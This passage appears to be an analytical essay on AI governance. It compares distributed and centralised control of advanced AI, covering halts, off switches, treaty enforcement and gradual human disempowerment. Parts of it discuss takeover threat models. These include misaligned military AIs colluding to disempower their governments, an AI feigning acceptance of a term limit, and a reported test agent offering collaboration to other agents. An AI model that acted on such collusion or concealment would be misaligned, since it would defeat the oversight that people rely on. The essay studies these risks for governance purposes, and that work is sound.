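Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that building one dominant AI is not the only path forward. He also prefers defensive measures where they are feasible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. He wants international coordination over AI, which would be a single authority only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one.

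Their main disagreement is about timing. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to merge or crush their competitors, and fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he thinks a careful company would fall further behind than that while making its AI safe. Tom Davidson replied that robots and factories take years to build, so a six-month lead might not matter much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that people would build defences in advance. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

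Buterin accepts that his approach could fail if progress came in a sudden leap. He told 80,000 Hours that in the worst case, whoever finds one breakthrough quickly finds all the others and takes over everything. So he and Kokotajlo disagree more about whether a balance of power would survive the arrival of superintelligence than about whether it would help.

One way to preserve the balance deliberately would be to keep several companies equally capable. Cotra considers this but thinks it conflicts with safety, because a closer race leaves less time for alignment. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell to outsiders any model they use internally. That would narrow the gap between a leading company and everyone else without requiring its competitors to catch up, though an outside body would have to verify compliance.

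### Would a surveillance state add to the danger?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok goes further than Buterin, arguing that the global surveillance state in Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world would *raise* existential risk. To stay in power, it would have to crush dissent, possibly by killing on a catastrophic scale. It would suppress harmless inventions that might upset the social order, while seeking nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. Having the power to solve a problem also wouldn't make it willing to do so. For example, economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, but almost every country still pays them.

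Critics replied that Tabarrok had overstated what Bostrom recommends, since Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if one malicious person could kill billions, and doesn't endorse it overall. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was loose. He still thought vaccines or protective equipment might deal with such a threat, but a threat they could deal with isn't the kind Bostrom had in mind.

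Tabarrok would rather rely on rapid, widespread invention. He assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote, and argues that when people make more inventions at once, a danger is less likely to arrive long before its antidote. The critics answered that a defence has to be deployed as well as discovered, and that a vaccine has to reach billions of people to counter a technology that may need only one user.

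In a small example, ten inventions arrive in random order, one of them deadly and one its antidote. If one arrives each year, the deadly one comes before the antidote half the time. If five arrive each year, it comes in an earlier year than the antidote only 28% of the time, because the two often arrive in the same year. But if the danger strikes in the year of its discovery and the antidote takes a year to reach everyone, faster invention increases the risk, from 50% at one invention a year to 72% at five.

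Tabarrok answered by counting something as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both arrive together. This definition rescues the argument but makes it much harder to believe that every danger has an antidote.

Critics also suggested that strong surveillance powers could be temporary, since the dangerous period might end. Tabarrok replied that this helps only if someone can reliably take the powers back. His criticisms of a surveillance state are still serious and don't depend on the argument about invention. They would count in favour of distributed management if many actors could contain the same dangers with less force.

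### When are five actors safer than one?

Suppose five independent actors each have a 2% chance of failing badly in any year. A single actor in their place would also have a 2% chance, and its failure would be a catastrophe. The five could be much safer or much more dangerous than the one, depending on how many of them would have to fail to cause a catastrophe.

| What causes a catastrophe | Risk per year | Risk over a century |
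|---|---|---|
| The single actor fails | 2% | 87% |
| Any one of five fails | 9.6% | over 99.9% |
| At least three of five fail in the same year | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| All five fail in the same year, independently | about 3 in a billion | about 3 in 10 million |
| All five fail in the same year, and a tenth of failures hit all five together | 0.2% | 18% |

The risk in the last row is far higher than in the one above it because shared failures account for almost all of it. A tenth of 2% is 0.2%, and adding more actors would not reduce that. If half of all failures hit everyone together, the risk would be 1% a year, and five actors would be only twice as safe as one.

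The figures for several failures in the same year also assume that an actor that fails recovers by the following year. If failures were independent and permanent, the chance that all five actors had failed by the end of a century would be 49%, not 3 in 10 million. If recovery took ten years on average, the chance that all five were down at once at some point in the century would be about 0.6%. A world of many actors therefore needs ways to repair failed actors and to survive while they are down.

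In practice, actors will contain some of each other's failures but not all. Five actors are safer than one if they can contain more than four in five of these failures. Twenty actors would have to contain more than nineteen in twenty, because there would be more failures. Rivalry could also make each actor more careless. If it doubled their failure rates to 4%, the yearly risk with five actors would be 18% if any one failure was fatal, but 0.4% if all five had to fail and a tenth of failures were shared.

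Decay can belong in different rows of the table, depending on the defence. If one country lets its air filters break down, most of the harm falls on its own people, and everyone else still has working filters. If one country stops inspecting laboratories that could build a dangerous AI, everyone is at risk. So defences that shield people from a threat tend to produce a world in which many of them must fail before disaster strikes everyone, while defences that find and stop threats at their source tend to produce one in which any gap may be fatal.

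This is a good reason to share Buterin's preference for defence, but it doesn't guarantee a defence against every danger. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders must protect many weak points while an attacker needs to succeed at only one. It proposes using aligned AI for defence. If no such defence works against some weapon, having many independent actors only increases the number who might use it.

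Capture is often easier to contain when power is distributed, because a dictator who seized one of five equal powers might have to defeat at least two others to dominate the world. But the powers may not stay equal, and the 23% estimate for extreme concentration of power applies to a world that starts with many actors.

### One optimist is enough

Many actors can cause a disaster even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies actions that affect everyone and that any member of a group can take alone. Each member acts if the benefits seem larger than the harms. Whether the action happens therefore depends on the most optimistic member, who has probably overestimated the benefits.

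One example is the Australian landowner Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done this but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N people has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that somebody goes ahead is:

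1 - (1 - p)^N

This is the same calculation that gives five actors a 9.6% risk when any one failure is fatal. In the paper's main example, a project's true value is -1, and people's estimates of it vary around that value with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the project worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. With twenty, as in a hypothetical case where any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the air, it is about 97%.

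Twenty AI companies deciding whether a model is safe to release would have the same problem. A single authority would wrongly release an unsafe model only 16% of the time, but it would also wrongly block 16% of projects whose benefit was as large as that model's harm. If five independent actors could each start such a beneficial project alone, the chance that all of them would wrongly refuse is about 0.01%. So having many actors makes it more likely that somebody builds a useful defence, but also more likely that somebody releases something harmful.

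Distributed management can also fail to reach worthwhile agreements. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when everybody has to take part, because one pessimist can block a good plan. With five countries and the same errors, the chance that at least one would refuse to join a worthwhile treaty is 58%. UN Security Council vetoes may sometimes work like this, though national interests also matter.

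Their remedy is for people to become more cautious about acting alone as the number who could act grows. In one version of the model, each of two people should go ahead with a project only if it seems worth at least 0.54, and each of four only if it seems worth at least 1. This would help with honest mistakes, but much less with a company that released a dangerous model to make money, because the remedy is designed for people who are all trying to serve the common good.

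### Could rival AI systems work together?

Separate governments might depend on AI systems that aren't independent of each other. Cotra expects every military to need AI to defend itself against other countries' AI. Developers will probably train these systems in broadly similar ways. If the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals.

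Suppose two militaries each have an AI with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the causes are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are misaligned. But if the AIs were trained in similar ways, so that when one is misaligned the other has a 60% chance of being misaligned too, the chance that both are rises to 6%. Two governments could have separate armies, laws and command structures and still share most of this risk.

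Adding more companies might not help. Abram Demski argued in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that even thousands of leading AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. He added that people would need AI to build the defences Buterin describes, so a coalition of misaligned systems could fail to build them or build them badly. Davidson thought people might notice this by asking an AI for the 50 most promising defences, getting a separate list from human experts, and treating any obvious omission from the AI's list as a warning sign.

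To collude, misaligned systems would also have to trust one another. In the same discussion, Davidson asked why they would make a deal with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single defector could expose the rest, and humans can offer it a reward through courts and contracts they already intend to uphold. Conspirators who are breaking the law and lying to seize power have less reason to believe each other's promises.

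Lukas Finnveden liked the idea of offering such deals but didn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thought people were unlikely to offer AI systems a large share of the future's resources, and might be unable to tell which of two accusers was telling the truth. The conspirators could also arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Another commenter thought a superintelligence would break its promise to humans, who would have no way to enforce it.

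There is a little evidence from much weaker systems that AI agents in separate runs may try to cooperate. A technical report quoted on Bruce Schneier's security blog, in *Entries Tagged "AI"* (2026), describes an agent that left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents undergoing the same test. Because those agents were all working on the same challenge, this doesn't show that rival armies' systems would betray their governments.

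Collusion is probably the most serious threat to distributed management, because it can reduce many seemingly separate protections to one. Still, even a small chance that one system would expose the others is an advantage over having copies of a single system do all the enforcing. Governments could improve that chance by using systems from developers with substantially different training methods, and by protecting and rewarding any AI that informs on the others.

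### How competition could remove human influence

Distributed management could also fail without any conspiracy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may lose influence because those who hand more decisions to AI get ahead of those who don't. A company that insists on human approval may decide too slowly to compete, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its army or economy may fall behind one that has automated them. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it, and each AI system may do exactly what its owners ask.

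Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One limits AI to protect its citizens' influence and grows by 3% a year, while the other has no such limits and grows by 6%. The cautious country's share of their combined output falls from 50% to 19% after 50 years, and to about 5% after a century. Its citizens may still control their own government, but that government has much less power over world events.

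*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully independent AI. From the outside, such a team might look like a person using a very good tool. These teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well, and more of the economy and culture would then drift away from what people want.

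Armies face similar pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will want to replace human operators with AI that is faster, potentially cheaper and free from human limits. As operations become more complex, nobody may be able to oversee them properly. The paper suggests that countries might have an interest in preserving human authority even in their enemies' armed forces, because fully autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than hostile humans.

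Governments and markets usually restrain each other, but Kulveit and colleagues think using one to fix the other could backfire. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with taxes on AI companies. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens then depend on the state for their income just as it stops depending on them for taxes.

The same paper suggests laws that require human oversight and taxes on AI revenue to fund human participation. According to the paper, such limits would probably serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. If only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies may end up in those where people have the least influence. This risk is a strong argument for coordination, and it is one failure that many actors competing freely could make worse than a single actor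 would.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this story leaves out resistance. All the feedback loops in the story reinforce the danger, but a society might also notice what was happening and push back through protest, political movements or open conflict. People's beliefs about AI could change events before AI itself does, just as depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

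This argument seems right about the early stages, when governments and companies still need people. It is less convincing about later stages, because automated police and workplaces would make protests and strikes less effective. Resistance is also not necessarily reassuring, since Jedlička thinks the social conflict over AI could itself be among the most consequential disruptions. The argument makes a smooth loss of human power seem less likely, but it adds several more turbulent ways that loss could happen.

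Losing influence for a while would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. People could be rich and comfortable and still be in that position, so economic growth wouldn't show that they were safe. They would need to act while they could still win an election, withhold their work or switch a system off.

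A securing actor could stop the race between countries, which is one cause of gradual disempowerment. Another cause could remain, because the actor might not need people's work or taxes. A treaty among many countries might also stop the race, if they could agree on one and enforce it.

### A singleton nobody chose

A world of many actors might also turn into a singleton by accident. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that if civilization has the same chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.5% a year, the chance is 39% after a century and 92% after five centuries. One country might win a war, or the leading companies might merge, as Kokotajlo expects. Several powers might have a shared AI system enforce their agreements and later find that they couldn't overrule it.

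In this way, distributed management could end in the outcome its defenders wanted to avoid, without anyone having planned a safe entry or chosen good values. So both arrangements risk locking in bad values. While there are still many actors, they can make different moral mistakes and learn from each other, but competition may favour whichever values help a state grow or fight.

The long-run outcome depends on whether the world is more likely to enter a good stable state or a bad one. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a good one and a 0.4% chance of entering a bad one. It then has a 20% chance of ending up in a good one. Halving both rates would double the average wait from 200 years to 400, but that chance would still be 20%. Delay improves it only if people use the extra time to make good states more likely or bad ones less likely.

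Someone who believed those figures might reasonably accept a deliberate centralized exit with a 10% entry risk and a 30% chance of bad values. That exit has a 63% chance of starting well, and if it then lasted, it would be much better than the 20% chance from waiting. But nobody knows the real ratio of the two yearly rates. If they were swapped, waiting would lead to a good stable state 80% of the time, and the exit would be a mistake.

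A stable state can exist without a singleton. Several powers might make a lasting agreement that prevents any of them from dominating the rest, with each side's AI systems checking that the others comply. The argument also assumes that the yearly chance of an accidental takeover stays constant. If that chance fell quickly enough, a world of many actors might last indefinitely.

### Learning from failures that people survive

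The strongest advantage of distributed management may be that people can make mistakes and still be in a position to recover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Where control could be regained, people would first contain the system by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. They would then remove the threat before switching anything back on, because hidden copies might otherwise start again.

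The worst incidents might require people to shut down essential services and accept terrible harm to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people could survive it. An AI might also be less likely to attempt a takeover if it couldn't be confident of success.

Having separate countries could make it easier to recover from a loss of control. If one country lost control of its AI systems, others could disconnect from it, keep their own power and food supplies running, and later help it rebuild. A securing actor that ran all these services through one system might have to shut down its own enforcement to regain control. But with separate countries, an AI could keep copies in one that refused to help, and that government's refusal might be enough to ruin a worldwide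 response.

Many actors also produce more experience of failure. Five actors that each fail at 2% a year have about one failure every ten years between them, while a single actor has one every fifty. The extra failures are useful only if people survive them. If each has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving ten is just 11%. If each failure people survive teaches them enough to cut the risk from the next one by a quarter, to 15% after the first and about 11% after the second, the chance of surviving ten rises to 45%, and the chance of surviving every later failure as well is about 43%.

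A single actor could copy some of this by trying new systems in one region first and publishing what went wrong. Learning from a failure of its whole organisation would be harder, because nobody outside would be strong enough to correct it.

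## Can central control be limited or temporary?

People who fear both an AI catastrophe and a permanent world ruler would like an authority that prevents the catastrophe and then steps down. Several proposals aim to create one by limiting its powers, specifying who can stop it or setting how long it lasts.

Proposals for limited or temporary central control all face a commitment problem. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project may also be strong enough to ignore its own end date. But if the authority is easy to remove, a government that wants to build dangerous AI can remove it and end the protection it provides.

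### An off switch for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to build what it calls an Off Switch, the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states could hold the switch, according to MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Governments could build it without agreeing to use it. If they did use it, they would first deal with any emergency, then pause development for months or years, and then adopt a moratorium that might last decades or even centuries.

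*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out MIRI's proposal in detail. A council that starts with the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 top AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The council would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, but people could still use existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. If a country refused to comply, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate.

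A halt like this guards well against subversion by AI, because the systems stay fairly weak and humans can do the inspecting. Anyone who captured the council would also gain much less power than by capturing a full singleton, since the council controls chips and research but not taxes or armies. According to MIRI's agenda, centralising control of computing power still carries a major risk of authoritarian control. The agenda rates the danger of bad lock-in as "Mid" for a jointly built halt and "High" for an American project to dominate AI. Scher and colleagues add that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history.

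That comparison favours a halt over a race to superintelligence, but it is little help in judging a halt in its thirtieth year. By then the council might have to monitor far more computers and researchers than it did at first.

### Who decides when a halt ends?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years, experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and the world would need strong controls on misuse and a closely monitored joint project to continue the work. Nobody knows how long this would take, and someone would have to judge whether the conditions had been met.

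Earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to make central control temporary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. They mostly set out how a country can leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later, though many countries don't recognise its withdrawal. A treaty can also decay without any country leaving it. No country has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated it.

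Finke recommends limiting AI training for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

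Under Finke's plan the limit ends unless the members agree to continue it, whereas MIRI's halt continues until they agree to stop it. Suppose five governments share control, and each has a 10% chance of blocking any given decision for a bad reason. Requiring all five to agree to renew a halt makes decay more likely, because the halt has a 59% chance of surviving one renewal and only a 21% chance of surviving three. Requiring all five to agree to end a halt makes lock-in more likely, because there is a 41% chance that at least one of them keeps it going when it is no longer needed.

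If the governments judged independently, a majority vote would reduce both error rates to about 1%. But a powerful government that lost the vote might not accept the result. An authority strong enough to make that government comply would also be hard to hold to its own end date.

People with an interest in the outcome will also try to influence the judgement. Finke notes that AI companies would work hard to satisfy the conditions on paper, while others might try to keep the agreement going after AI had become safe. The authority's own staff would be in the second group, because they would lose their jobs and power when the danger ended.

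### How better algorithms wear down a halt

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that it falls to about a sixth. For illustration, the table assumes that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train when the halt begins.

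| Years after the halt begins | Chips needed, with threefold gains each year | Chips needed, with sixfold gains each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 77 |
| 6 | 137 | 2 |
| 8 | 15 | under 1 |

At the slower rate, a developer could train the model on fewer than 16 chips after about eight years, which would keep it below the council's monitoring threshold. At the faster rate, this would take just under five years. The council could keep lowering its limits, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

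They propose banning the research instead, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Inspectors could interview these people and protect whistleblowers. If the ban slowed progress from its usual pace, threefold a year, to a tenth of that pace, the eight years would become about 80. Progress might also slow on its own, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments and good ideas may get harder to find. But a single discovery can undo years of enforcement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

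So a halt either becomes easier to evade or has to control more of what people do and study. More intrusive controls protect the halt from weakening over time, but they give more power to anyone who takes control of it.

More chips can also undermine a pause, even if algorithms don't improve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power. One starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, which is still paused. If it cheated after complying for a year, the extra chips would cut that to 8.6 months, and after two years to 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice cheating and respond.

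Inspections deter cheating only if the cheat is likely enough to get caught in time. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race, which is what follows if the other side catches it. With a chance p of getting caught, cheating is worth 3.2 - 2.2p on average, so p must be at least 32% to make honesty the better choice. Gan calculates p as:

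p = 1 - exp(-mw)

Here m is the monthly rate at which inspectors discover cheating, and w is the number of months in which a discovery still helps. As w shrinks, deterring cheating requires a higher m, which costs the countries more. After 18.9 months, enough inspection to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If inspection cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. If inspection cost twice as much, cooperation would never begin.

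The payoffs are invented, and Gan assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive, even if brief. In the model, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first once its scheduled pause ended. But the model is still some evidence that a halt meant to last for decades has to stop the growth in chips or make inspection very cheap.

The AI Futures Project instead wants to keep the delay short. Its *AI 2040* recommends a deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by someone who helped write the scenario, explains why the delay isn't longer. Arms agreements tend to fall apart, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors might also miss about 1.5% of the world's chips, and a country that used them for a secret project could gain a decisive advantage after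 somewhat more than a decade.

### A joint body that states can switch off

Multi-sovereign deterrence, a 2026 design, is more centralised and has stronger checks. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced chips into a few monitored sites. It could use the most powerful AI only for limited purposes, such as alignment research and building defences, and members could run approved AI systems on its chips. Over time it would return computing power to the states and mainly carry out inspections.

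The member states would keep two ways to stop the central body. A large enough minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off its chips remotely. If that failed, a well-armed state could bomb its sites, which would be far from any city for that reason. These powers are meant to protect against a coup inside the body or subversion by a misaligned AI, since neither would remove them.

The size of the minority involves a trade-off. Suppose each of ten governments has a 5% chance per year of trying to switch off a body that is working properly, and a 50% chance of trying to switch off a captured one.

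| Governments needed to switch it off | Chance per year of a needless shutdown | Chance of stopping a captured body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 6 of 10 | under 0.001% | 38% |

A three-of-ten threshold looks like a good compromise, since an authority can then be fairly safe from single troublemakers and still removable. But the figures assume that governments decide independently. If they all relied on the body's AI for advice, or feared losing access to it, the chance of stopping a captured body could be far lower. Anyone who captured the body would also try to disable the switches before anyone else noticed.

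### Would anyone use the switch?

States may also be unwilling to use a switch that works. A similar arrangement in Plan A would let the United States and China each destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, and their chips would depend on messages from the United States.

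Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that either side would carry out the threat. Suppose China catches the United States cheating. If China destroys the American data centres, it can expect to lose its own. It might still lose the race that followed, because the Americans could already have copied their improved AI to somewhere safe. To stop a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but here that fear would discourage China from punishing the cheating.

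*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, suggests that the threat could also backfire, because a country whose economy depended less on chips might trigger the destruction just to gain an advantage. Radar can show that somebody has launched missiles, but experts might disagree about whether a training run was dangerous. The critique also objects that the two governments would have no agreed way to settle such a disagreement except by threatening each other. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this would be better than the present situation and invited suggestions for a better procedure.

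The threat of a smaller punishment would be more credible. The joint body in multi-sovereign deterrence could first deny a cheating country its best models, then all advanced models, and then some of its ordinary computing power. None of these steps would wreck the world economy, so governments would be less afraid to take them. But they might be too slow to stop a project only weeks from superintelligence, and they would not affect a state with its own hidden chips.

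Shared control between governments also leaves their citizens exposed to surveillance. Plan A would let inspectors read most of what people ask AI systems to do, with stronger privacy for a small share of consumer use. According to the critique, each government could punish the other for secret AI research, but neither would have a reason to punish the other for spying on its own people. A commenter argued more generally that any plan that avoids concentrating power has a close variant that concentrates it, and that the people in charge will prefer that variant. The author answered that surveillance would be worse without the deal, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how they used it.

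The commenter seems right about safeguards that protect only people outside the agreement. Limits last better when someone who can enforce them also benefits from them. Each government wants to keep the other from cheating, so both have a reason to defend chip inspections. Privacy would need a defender too, such as courts or legislatures that can withhold the messages that keep the chips running.

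### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Forethought suggests that as the stock of chips grows, reliable AI systems could take over the decision to destroy a cheater's data centres. They wouldn't delay for days or take the next election into account. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a less drastic version, in which AI systems enforce a treaty from inside each country.

Two states would agree on a treaty and train an AI to understand and uphold it. They would then make sure that every military and police AI, and every robot, on both sides was aligned with the treaty. Each country would keep its own forces, but they would refuse orders to break the treaty and would stop anyone from building AI that ignored it. If the two sides disagreed about what a clause meant, they could consult the original treaty AI. MacAskill thinks both sides might want such treaties because they would avoid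 the waste of war and economic conflict.

For this to work, each side has to check the other's systems, which requires much better tools for reading an AI's internal states than exist today. Inspectors would also have to search for hidden chips and factories, because a government could submit 10,000 loyal treaty robots for inspection and keep 1,000 disloyal ones in a mountain.

If the tools did work, AI enforcement could solve the commitment problem almost completely. The treaty could set a date for the authority's powers to end, after which its own forces would stop obeying it. The authority could then become powerless even if it had been overwhelmingly strong the day before. A date is also much easier to interpret than an instruction to preserve democracy, so its meaning is less likely to change over time.

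But everything would then depend on the AI. The treaty would protect against decay, since it would hold even if a new president lost interest, and against capture, since no general could order the robots to seize the capital. It would make subversion more dangerous, because one flaw in the treaty AI could affect both armies at once. MacAskill notes that such treaties could bind countries indefinitely, so a badly written one could lock in its mistakes. A short first term would limit that harm only if the AI gave up control when the term ended.

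Plan A postpones this step until people are very confident in their AI systems, perhaps around 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, aligned AI systems would then take over the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected or appointed leaders would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear weapons and refuse to launch them in a coup. This order makes sense because people should trust an AI with much smaller decisions before they let it overrule a president. It also means AI enforcement can't secure the years before 2040, when the deal would be most fragile.

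### Short pauses that people renew

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that the country leading in AI could start much smaller, by pausing frontier development for a month. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on track to reach a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. A month is short enough for one country to pause alone without losing its lead. Its leaders might then decide that they needed another month, and then perhaps several more.

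He applies the same idea to government. Once people had aligned AI of about human ability, the leading country could invite every other country to a convention, which would have one month to write a constitution for the new era. If that wasn't long enough, the convention could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again. People could reflect for as long as they needed without setting a time limit at the start, and later decisions would benefit from better information and more capable AI advisers.

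A pause that is renewed monthly can begin without anyone conquering anything, so starting one carries little risk, and a mistake in a one-month rule does little lasting damage. Its weakness is that it can lapse. If each renewal has a 95% chance of success, the pause has only a 54% chance of lasting a year and less than a 5% chance of lasting five. A 90% chance of lasting five years would require a 99.8% chance of success at each renewal. Yearly renewals would give fewer opportunities to quit, but each one would be a bigger commitment.

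Commenters also raised the opposite worry. Jacob Watts observed that a world that adopts a constitution for a month and then for a year is getting locked in for longer and longer stretches, which may be different from reflecting more. OscarD expected people who favour fast AI progress to oppose even a one-month pause because they would see it as the first step towards an indefinite one.

MacAskill opens the same post with lock-in escape velocity, the process by which a ruler turns temporary power into permanent power, and presents his proposal as a good version of it. Watts pointed out that a ruler has an obvious reason to use power to get more of it, but it is less clear why people who have reflected a little would choose to reflect more, since their motives may change along the way.

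An outside observer might find it hard to tell a good pause from an entrenched one, because both would look like a series of successful renewals. Renewal votes are a meaningful check only if the people voting could refuse. If they depended on the pause for their jobs, information and security, even a tenth unanimous vote would mean very little. The convention could reduce this danger by choosing new delegates each time, barring anyone who holds power under the temporary constitution from voting to extend it, and requiring a larger majority for longer terms. Those rules would make it harder for rulers to entrench themselves, but a good pause would also be more likely to lapse.

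### What could make an end date believable?

These proposals suggest a partial answer to the commitment problem. An authority can be strong against anyone who breaks the rules and still depend on many others for permission to continue. Its chips and robots could stop working every six months unless several independent governments approved another term. Those governments could then end the authority by withholding their approval, without having to defeat it.

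The authority would have six months at a time to escape this arrangement, perhaps by building robots that needed no approval or by persuading the governments to hand over their keys. Independent inspectors would therefore have to watch the authority's factories at least as closely as everyone else's. Like the auditors who guard against coups, they would need their own money and experts, and AI that didn't come from the authority.

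AI systems that respect the time limit would add another layer of protection. They would only need to stop following the authority's orders when its term expired, and they could do that without being wise or sharing anyone's deeper values. But a system with its own reasons for keeping the authority in place could pretend to accept the limit until the term ended.

Suppose the governments' keys, the inspectors and the AI limits each have a 20% chance of failing against an authority that wants to stay in power. If they fail independently, all three fail 0.8% of the time. Shared failures would again matter more. A single plan might defeat all three by exploiting a chip supplier, communications network or AI developer that they all depend on. If such a plan worked in 10% of cases, the authority would escape control at least that often.

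This arrangement also gives the key holders power over everyone else. A government could threaten to withhold its approval unless it received money or territory. Requiring approval from seven out of ten governments would let the authority survive up to three refusals, but any four governments could still end it by refusing.

### If control ends before the defences are ready

Ending a halt early can leave the world worse off than never starting one. Under Plan A, software progress would stop around 2030 while chip production continued. Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster.

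One that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. More countries and companies would be able to start one. They could also immediately use all the dangerous techniques that researchers published during the pause and regulators banned. Because a cheater could win so quickly, every government would have more reason to cheat first, which could bring down the deal.

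How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would have been without the deal. If an uncontrolled explosion in 2030 were almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual, the stockpile could create a new danger.

Forethought leans towards stopping the growth in chips instead and letting software improve slowly. This would leave fewer chips to fuel a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Governments could also build more chips later, whereas persuading them to destroy a stockpile would be very hard. But better software is easier to steal than a data centre. It may also lead to AI systems that reason in ways people can't read, while larger versions of today's systems could do the same work while reasoning in plain language.

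Finke warns that if a halt has a fixed end date, companies confident of that date would spend the last months preparing to race. Raising the limit in small steps would make such preparation less rewarding, and people could see how each step went before taking the next.

The earlier example shows how much the state of the defences matters. In that example, the exit had a 10% entry risk and a 10% chance of bad values, and it lowered the yearly hazard from 0.002 to 0.0005. Suppose instead that the authority leaves after 50 years, and that even one with bad values leaves on time without doing permanent harm. Then only the entry risk remains, which adds about 0.105 to the accumulated hazard, while the 50 safer years subtract 0.075. If the yearly hazard then returns to 0.002, the accumulated hazard stays higher than it would have been without the attempt.

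If people use the 50 years to build defences that halve the old hazard, the temporary authority breaks even about 80 years after it took power, compared with 140 years for the permanent one. But if it leaves behind a stockpile that doubles the hazard to 0.004, the world falls further behind each year afterwards.
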